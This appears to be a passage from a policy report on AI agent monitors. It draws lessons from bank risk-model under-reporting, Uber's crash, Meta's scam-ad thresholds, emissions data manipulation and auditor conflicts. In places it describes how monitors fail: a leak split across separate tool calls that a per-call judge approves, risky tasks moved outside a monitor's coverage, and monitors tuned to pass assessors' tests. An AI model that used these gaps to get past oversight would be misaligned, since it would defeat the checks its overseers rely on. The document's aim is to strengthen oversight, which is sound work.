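Banks must fund part of their business with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Riskier assets require more capital. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, sets international rules that allow large banks to use their own models to measure some of these risks. Capital is expensive to raise, so a bank gains if its model produces a low estimate of risk.

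For trading, the estimate is called value at risk. At the 99% level, it is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures from the 2002 to 2013 public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe. There are 497 observations, each for one bank in one quarter. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce, but the average was only 0.09 in 2002–2006 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

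Markets were unusually turbulent in the crisis, so even honestly built models would have failed. Begley and colleagues therefore tested whether exceptions rose more at banks that had just become short of capital, and found that they did. When a bank's capital ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. The economists estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%.

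The study's design helps separate the effect of the incentive from honest error. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value at risk and still have one exception in a hundred days, so risk-taking alone cannot explain the result. The analysis also adjusts for lasting differences between banks, such as poor modelling skills, and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. It does not rule out that a bank's model happened to get worse just as its capital fell.

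To address this, Begley and colleagues used a jump in the regulatory penalty. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the "green" zone and faces no special scrutiny. With five to nine, it enters the "yellow" zone, where its capital requirement rises and it must show that its model is sound. A bank with three exceptions in the past nine months can expect to stay green if it is careful, but one with four can expect to turn yellow anyway, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. The two banks probably have models of similar quality.

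Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those in the yellow zone averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those in the green zone. This difference fits the incentive, but only 24 of the 445 observations in the full comparison were in the yellow zone. A bank with seven exceptions may also simply have a worse model than one with two. The link between low capital and later exceptions is better evidence, but it too was concentrated in periods of severe market stress, when banks with weak models could also have lost the most capital. Begley and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because large banks update their models often.

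### Default estimates at German banks

A study of German banks was able to compare two estimates of the same risk. Before 2007, most corporate loans carried a fixed capital charge. New rules then let banks base the charge on their own estimate of the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

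*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach. The main test covers 2008 to 2012 and looks at companies that borrowed from at least two of these 45. Suppose a machinery maker borrows from two of them. Both banks estimate the chance that it will default, but only one has already moved its loan to the new approach and would hold less capital if its estimate were lower.

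For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Across all loans under the new approach, the average estimated chance of default was 1.8%, while the actual annual default rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the requirement had used actual default rates.

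Because the comparison is between loans to the same company, the understatement is hard to explain by banks moving their safest borrowers to the new approach first. Further tests adjust for differences between banks. Supervisors also approved the better-performing models earlier, which should have made the estimates that affected capital more accurate. The understatement was greatest for borrowers where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital, and estimates were lower at banks with little capital to spare. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that the people setting the price knew about the risk.

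Banks did not significantly change their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new approach, so the low estimates don't mean anyone falsified them. But by 2009, estimates for loans issued in the first year of the new rules had fallen short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans issued the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

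*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern among banks that lend to a borrower together, where those with less capital reported lower risk estimates. These studies are relevant to agent monitors because they show a bias that a search for an incriminating memo would probably miss. Detecting it requires comparing many estimates with outcomes, or with estimates from people who have less to gain.

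### Testing below the threshold

The test that U.S. Bank stopped would be easy to adapt to agents. Suppose a monitor flags actions that score above 80 for risk, and 20,000 actions in a month score between 70 and 80. The developer picks 200 of these at random and has people investigate them as if the monitor had flagged them, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes per action. If ten are harmful, then about 5% of the 20,000 are harmful, or roughly 1,000 actions. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. The developer can then lower the threshold, or explain why the extra reviews are not worth doing, and repeat the test later.

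Sampling actions just below the threshold means that fewer need to be reviewed. If one in 10,000 actions is harmful, a random sample of 200 of all the agent's actions has only about a 2% chance of including a harmful one. But the test misses harmful actions that the judge wrongly scores far below the threshold, and it would have found nothing in the transactions that TD Bank never monitored. A developer also needs to sample activity its monitor doesn't cover, especially where it expects the most risk.

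The person who wants fewer alarms should not be able to cancel the test. At U.S. Bank, the test results gave the bank a reason to spend more, and it could stop testing. A developer could commit in advance to a testing schedule and send every result to its board or an outside assessor, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

### Independent validation after the 2026 guidance

Validation means checking whether a model works as intended. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance said that validation should generally be done by people who had not developed the model and had no stake in its approval. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced that guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement about models used to detect money laundering, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

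Under the Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validators examine a model's assumptions and data, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep checking as products and customers change. Banks should do the same for models they buy. The guidance still calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. It also mentions conflicts between the teams that develop models and those that validate them.

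But the guidance now puts the quality of the review ahead of the reviewers' position in the organisation. This has some merit, because an independent team that doesn't understand the model adds little. However, it also makes it easier for a bank to use reviewers who are close to the developers, and an outsider can check an organisation chart more easily than the rigour of a review.

The guidance is not binding, and regulators say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank that deploys an AI agent has to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of these systems.

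### Penalties for bad forecasts

In Basel backtesting, regulators count a bank's exceptions over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three. By chance, it will produce five or more about 11% of the time, so a few exceptions carry no penalty.

Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement is roughly its reported value at risk, scaled to a ten-day period, times a multiplier. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions, rises for five to nine, and reaches 4 at ten.

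| What the bank reports | Capital at the lowest multiplier (3) | Capital at the highest multiplier (4) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (accurate) | $300 million | $400 million |
| $80 million (20% too low) | $240 million | $320 million |
| $70 million (30% too low) | $210 million | $280 million |

A bank that understates its risk by 20% saves $60 million of capital until its exceptions raise its multiplier. Even at the maximum multiplier, it needs only $20 million more than an accurate bank at the lowest. A bank that understates its risk by 30% needs less capital than the accurate bank even at the maximum. The multiplier alone is therefore a weak deterrent, especially for a bank that needs capital now and expects to raise it more cheaply later. A stronger deterrent is that regulators can, in extreme cases, suspend the bank's model and make it use a harsher standard formula.

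Begley and colleagues' results also suggest that sudden jumps in penalties are a problem, because they give a bank already heading for the yellow zone less reason to be careful. A penalty that rose steadily with each exception would avoid this, but it would also punish more banks for bad luck.

### Minimum requirements that a model cannot reduce

A floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. The regulator calculates the capital requirement with a standard formula and lets the bank's model reduce it only to a set percentage of that amount. With an illustrative floor of 75%, a bank whose standard requirement is €100 million must hold at least €75 million in capital, even if its own model produces a figure of €60 million. The regulator can enforce the floor without proving the model wrong. Behn and colleagues say their findings support the limits on model-based reductions in Basel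 III, the latest version of the rules, and more generally simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

A floor makes a bank with unusually safe loans hold more capital than it needs. Floors also leave some incentive to understate risk, because a bank in this example still gains by lowering its estimate from €95 million to €75 million.

Floors could work well for agents. For the online shop, one rule might hold any message that sends customer records to an unapproved address until a person reviews it, whatever score the judge gives. A regulator or large customer could also require every developer to monitor a minimum share of the actions that affect outsiders. Developers could then adjust their thresholds for everything else but not remove these protections.

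### How far the comparison holds for agents

Banks are legally required to report suspicious activity in a standard form to a known recipient. U.S. Bank's investigators could therefore judge each transaction by whether the bank should have reported it. Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but a suspicious tool call usually wouldn't be nearly serious enough to qualify. Developers mostly decide for themselves which alarms count as real, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

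Agent monitoring also lacks the outcome data that made the two bank-model studies possible. Banks know about a trading loss by the end of the day and usually about a default within a year or so, but a developer may never find out that a monitor let a harmful action through. Money-laundering monitors have the same weakness, because a bank may never learn whether the suspicion in a suspicious activity report was right.

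Staged attacks can partly fill the gap. If a developer says that its monitor misses 10% of a certain kind of attack, an assessor can run 100 new ones and expect about ten misses. If the developer's figure is right, the chance of 20 or more misses is only about 0.2%, so that many would justify requiring more human review until the monitor improves. This would work like backtesting, but only for attacks that resemble the staged ones. Developers that keep full transcripts can also use a better judge to recheck past activity, much as U.S. Bank reanalysed its old transactions.

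Examiners with a legal right to inspect a company's systems are the hardest part of bank oversight to replace, since AI developers generally have none. Such examiners can still fail, as U.S. Bank's staff deceived theirs for years and TD Bank's coverage gap lasted more than six years. An AI developer may change its models and settings many times in six years, so an examiner that slow would mostly be studying systems the developer had already replaced. But investigators who could compel documents eventually established what both banks had done and, at U.S. Bank, why.

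The incentives also differ, because a money launderer is a paying customer and a bank can profit directly from activity its monitor misses. When a shop's agent emails order records to a stranger, the shop usually gains nothing except the money it saves on monitoring. This is a reason to expect agent developers to behave better than these banks did. But the banks loosened or neglected their monitors despite a legal duty to run them, and most agent developers have no such duty.

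## Self-run checks on emissions, vehicles and advertising

Evidence about self-run monitors also comes from outside banking, including a crash investigation, leaked company documents and satellite measurements. The closest precedent for an agent monitor is the emergency braking system in one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Like a monitor that can block an agent's actions, the system had to identify real dangers quickly, and its developer worried about false alarms.

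### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence of events from the car's data and video.

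The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was crossing into the car's path.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, which it called "action suppression", for any emergency that required very hard braking. It gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

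When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained, and even the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation just to soften the impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, because sudden braking on a public road is also dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though not necessarily because the test car had braked suddenly.

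The delay alone probably did not decide the outcome, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have cut the impact speed only to 30–35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have slowed to the low twenties, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at that speed.

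The more serious failure was that the system detected the danger so late. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. A judge model that checks each of an agent's tool calls separately has a similar weakness. It might approve a call that opens a customer file, another that compresses it and a third that uploads the archive, even though together they leak the file.

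### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated how its system would have handled 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The technical obstacle had been real, but the companies were able to solve it after the crash. Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with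 Volvo to decide which system's braking commands would take priority.

With Volvo's braking off, the operator was the main safeguard. Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew to one, after a new tablet made recording easier. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The Tempe operator had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip that ended in the crash, and she spent 34%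 of the driving time looking down towards it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with weak state oversight and the woman's decision to cross where she did. It also noted that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system. Testers in Anthropic's experiment had the same problem when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

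Each of Uber's decisions had a plausible explanation, but each made the company more dependent on its remaining safeguards. The braking delay relied on an attentive operator, and Uber then removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator wasn't watching the road. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. An agent developer could reduce this risk by recording which safeguard each exemption relies on. Before cutting human review, it could then see which loose thresholds it had justified by saying that a person would check.

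After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, tested the effects and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the original speed. Still, gradually tightening a monitor and counting the extra false alarms is a sensible way to find out how strict it can be, and Uber could have tried this on a closed course before the crash.

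### Meta's 95% threshold and revenue limit

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns money from scam advertisements that it fails to stop, whereas Uber gained nothing from failing to detect a pedestrian. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about how Meta handled these advertisements. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the investigation. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud.

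Under the cost formula for choosing a threshold, c / (c + aH), a 95% cut-off suits a company that loses 19 times as much from banning an honest advertiser as from keeping a fraudulent one. A high threshold for a permanent ban can be fair, because a mistaken ban could ruin a small business. But Meta's own losses do not include most of the harm to the victims of fraudulent advertisers.

Meta did take some action against likely fraudsters below 95%, by charging them more to win the auctions in which advertisers compete for space. This reduced the number of scam advertisements it sold but raised its income from each one. Meta said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly, which suggests that the policy helped users at some cost to the company. However, Meta still ran advertisements from businesses that its own systems had flagged as likely fraudulent.

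Under a second limit, described in a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. The limit also counted revenue from honest advertisements blocked by mistake. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with higher legal risk. If the limit was binding, the team could have given up only about 4% of that revenue, or somewhat more if other advertisers bought the freed space.

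Meta disputes this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the documents a selective view that distorted Meta's approach. He said an internal estimate that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scams and other banned advertising was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements. He did not give a corrected figure.

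According to the documents, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Meta also blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some bigger customers could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

In 2022, Meta told staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers and reduce revenue. This is consistent with a company paying more attention to harm that affects its own business, but it isn't conclusive because impersonation may also have been easier to detect.

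Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is stronger evidence that it could have done more. In 2024, it calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. According to an internal document, Meta had asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always temporary. He also said that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble efforts against scams everywhere.

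Meta's main evidence of progress is a fall in complaints. In November 2025, Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising that year. The following month, he said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year (Carrier Management, 2025). Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, but people also stop complaining when complaints achieve nothing. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages. Repeated random checks of the advertisements people see would be more convincing evidence.

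The expected penalties were too small to change Meta's incentives much. Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, less than a third of what it earned in six months from the scam advertisements with higher legal risk. According to one document, its leadership decided to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy. An agent developer that charges for each completed task would have a similar incentive to loosen its monitor if the monitor blocked many tasks that customers would pay for.

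### Chinese power plants and satellite readings

Outsiders can measure some kinds of pollution without a company's help, whereas they could not easily count the scams that Meta missed. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared sulphur dioxide readings from power plants' own monitors with a NASA satellite's measurements above the plants. Sulphur dioxide is a pollutant that forms when coal burns.

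In July 2014, China tightened its limit for existing coal plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas to 200 in most places. In "key regions", which were heavily polluted and populous, the limit fell to 50. Karplus and colleagues collected hourly readings from 256 plants in four provinces. For the satellite comparison, they used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres, to reduce interference from other power plants' emissions.

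| | Other regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit | 200 mg/m³ | 50 mg/m³ |
| Change in the plants' own readings | −32.5% | −51% |
| Change in satellite readings | −20.8% | about zero |

The study reports changes in logarithms as percentages, so its 51% fall is actually a fall of about 40%. The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so its readings should fall by less than the plants' own readings. But if the two measures had moved together in key regions as they did elsewhere, the satellite reading would have fallen by about a third.

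Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible that some plants manipulated their data. Emissions from nearby factories did not seem to explain the gap. Plants in key regions also reported much better compliance after periods of missing data, which lasted 19 days on average, while plants elsewhere showed little change. Penalties for falsifying readings had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a manager who expected to exceed the limit had a reason to falsify the readings.

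Alternatively, the monitors may have been accurate, but some plants may have moved production to dirtier units without monitors. Moving an agent's risky tasks outside its monitor's coverage would have the same effect.

The sample was also small. The key-region comparison rests on 190 monthly observations, probably from only seven or eight plants, and the estimated fall in the plants' own readings is imprecise. Many plants there evidently reported readings above the stricter limit, since the share of hourly readings that complied dropped from 100% to around 50% after it took effect. Manipulation therefore seems to have been far from universal.

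Some outside records could help check agent monitors, though none is equivalent to a satellite. If a shop reports that its agent sent 10,000 emails in a month but its email provider counts 14,000, the monitor may have missed 4,000. The provider's count would not show whether any of those emails were harmful.

### Making missing readings expensive

US power plants also install and maintain their own emissions monitors. When a monitor stops producing valid data, the plant must fill the gap with a prescribed estimate, which becomes less favourable to the plant as gaps grow longer or more frequent. The rules for sulphur dioxide appear in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*.

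| Share of operating hours with valid data | What the plant reports for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | For gaps up to 24 hours, the average of the readings just before and after. For longer gaps, that average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | The same average for gaps up to 8 hours. For longer gaps, that average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
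| 80% to under 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Under 80% | The maximum potential concentration |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours with valid readings. Suppose a plant's emissions usually measure 200 parts per million, and its maximum potential concentration is 1,500. If its monitor works only three hours out of four, the plant reports 200 for those hours and 1,500 for the fourth, an average of 525. Plants must hold enough emission permits to cover what they report, so this one needs more than two and a half times as many as it would with a working monitor. Plants that can prove their pollution controls were running may use lower figures for the missing hours.

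A plant could still gain from a short, well-timed gap in monitoring. If a plant with an otherwise good record burned unusually dirty coal for ten hours with the monitor off, it would report the average of the cleaner hours before and after. That would break the requirement to monitor continuously, and repeated gaps would move the plant into the stricter categories. The rule removes most of the benefit of neglecting a monitor, but regulators still have to look for suspicious short gaps.

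The monitors rarely stop in practice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2021) found that plants measured 99.4% of the required hourly data from 2015 to 2019 and used substitute values for the other 0.6%. About 42% of the substitute values came from methods very likely to overstate emissions, so gaps can be costly. The figures do not show how much of the good record is due to the rule, since plants also have a legal duty to monitor. They also do not show whether the monitors' readings were accurate.

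A similar rule for agents could count harmful actions in unmonitored activity as misses. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees but covers only half of the agent's activity, the developer would have to report a catch rate of 45%, assuming that harmful actions are equally common in both halves. A stricter version would assume that they are as common in the unmonitored half as in the worst month the developer has measured. Actions that go through while the monitor is down would also count as unmonitored. This would give developers a reason to fix gaps promptly and to avoid gateways that let actions proceed when a check fails to run.

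The rule needs a reliable count of total activity. A power plant cannot easily hide its running hours, because it supplies electricity to others. For a shop's agent, the model provider's bills could show roughly how many calls the agent made. An AI laboratory that runs its own models has no such bills, so an assessor would have to inspect its internal computing records.

### Test results and self-certified devices

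Accurate test data can still mislead if the product behaves differently in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and driving pattern. It ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

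A developer could configure a monitor to be stricter on an assessor's account than on customers' accounts. Less deliberately, it could keep improving the monitor on the same set of staged attacks until the monitor detected those attacks but few others. Assessors can reduce both risks by placing new staged attacks in ordinary sessions without telling the staff who configure the monitor.

In the US, the makers of electronic devices that log truck drivers' hours test the devices themselves. Federal rules generally allow truck drivers no more than 11 hours of driving after ten consecutive hours off duty. Most drivers who must keep records of their hours use one of these devices, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The maker certifies that the device meets the technical requirements and registers it with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Trucking companies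 then choose a device from the agency's public list.

This arrangement is cheap and let many products reach the market quickly. But some trucking companies may prefer a device that makes it easy to alter a driver's recorded hours, which gives its maker a reason to certify it anyway. The companies that most need a strict logger may then buy the weakest one. Developers buying agent monitors could likewise pick the product that interrupts their agents least.

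The agency can remove devices from the list, and it removed a number in 2025. Trucking companies typically have up to 60 days to replace a removed device, and may be relying on inadequate records until they do. In December 2025, the agency announced that it would vet makers' applications more strictly to keep more inadequate devices off the list. A similar check of agent monitors before sale could test each product on a fresh set of harmful and harmless actions. The check would not show how customers later configure the product, and a monitor that passed on strict settings could be nearly useless on permissive ones.

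### When self-policing went with better performance

Some companies do police themselves well. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied firms that voluntarily reported their own regulatory violations and committed to monitoring themselves. These firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement away from them, and the results suggest this was justified.

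An earlier working paper by Toffel and Short found that facilities committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. There was strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean compliance records, but none at those with more problematic histories. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that reported a violation would therefore have trusted some that had not improved.

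The improvement may not be entirely due to self-reporting. A company that reports its own violation may already have hired better staff or decided to spend more on safety. It also knows that a regulator could inspect it and discover the violation anyway. The findings therefore support self-policing alongside outside enforcement, but are weaker evidence of how companies behave without outside inspections.

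This is a reason to treat voluntary disclosures about agent monitors as a good sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described gaps in their own monitoring, and punishing every admission would encourage developers to keep quiet. A regulator could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a gap before anyone else finds it, and that also fixes it and shares the relevant records. It would still need to inspect some of these developers at random, because a company might report a small gap to distract from a larger one.

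The condition about past compliance is harder to apply. Power plants and factories can have years of inspection records, but most agent developers have never had an inspector test their monitors, so a clean record may only mean that nobody has checked. Until inspection records exist, regulators would have little basis for deciding which developers have earned lighter scrutiny.

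## Who picks and pays the outside auditor

An outside auditor can test a developer's monitor without having to put up with its false alarms. But in most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor then has a conflict of interest too, because it may lose the client to a more lenient rival if it reports too many problems. An experiment in India tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest audits.

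### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant usually hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and exhaust gas, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800 to carry out, and plants in the experiment's control group paid about $480, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

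For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other half and paid the auditors a flat fee of $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earning $700.

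Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

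Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the rechecks found that 59% did. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the rechecked readings would also have clustered just below the limit. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters harder on those days. That could explain part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain why nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow range just below the limit.

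The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings in the control group account for some of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

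The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants.

### Which changes made the difference

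The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test these changes separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Rechecks alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because plants would hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

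The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed then. Auditors in the usual system also reported more accurately after a recent recheck at one of their plants, which is tentative evidence that rechecks improve accuracy even without the other reforms.

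Neither finding isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. A regulator that copied only one of them for monitor audits would be guessing that it works on its own. The regulator would also need a permanent source of money, since the researchers raised the fund for the study.

### Competing to please the client

Competition between auditors can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where drivers choose who tests their vehicle. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's vehicle. Restrictions on test prices left facilities fewer legitimate ways to compete. Areas with more facilities may differ in other ways that affect pass rates, but the risk of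 losing customers gives facilities a reason to be lenient. Having more audit firms may therefore not make audits stricter if AI developers choose their own auditors.

Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, provide evidence on how the source of payment affects ratings. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where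 the issuer had more need of a generous rating.

However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because issuers share more information with an agency they hire. But an agency could have become better informed about most bonds and still rated its most profitable clients too generously.

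Having investors pay for credit ratings would not remove the conflict either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. Audits paid for by an agent's customers could have a similar bias. For example, a bank that has already replaced much of its support staff with an agent may not want to hear that the agent's monitor is weak.

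Ownership can also affect an assessor's judgement. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied companies in which Moody's two large, stable shareholders had important investments. Moody's rated these companies' bonds more favourably relative to S&P, and the difference grew with the size and duration of the investments. An audit firm whose main investor also owns part of an AI developer would raise the same concern, even if the developer had no say in choosing the auditor.

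### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show visitors that the sites met its privacy standards. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared certified sites with others in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. The safety-rating service SiteAdvisor classed 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites as untrustworthy, and 2.5% of the rest.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman attributes the result to lax checks, which make a seal most attractive to sites that need help looking trustworthy. The seal need not have made any site worse. A stricter competitor, BBBOnline, did not have the same problem. A certificate for agent monitors that is easy to get could similarly attract the developers whose monitors customers have most reason to doubt.

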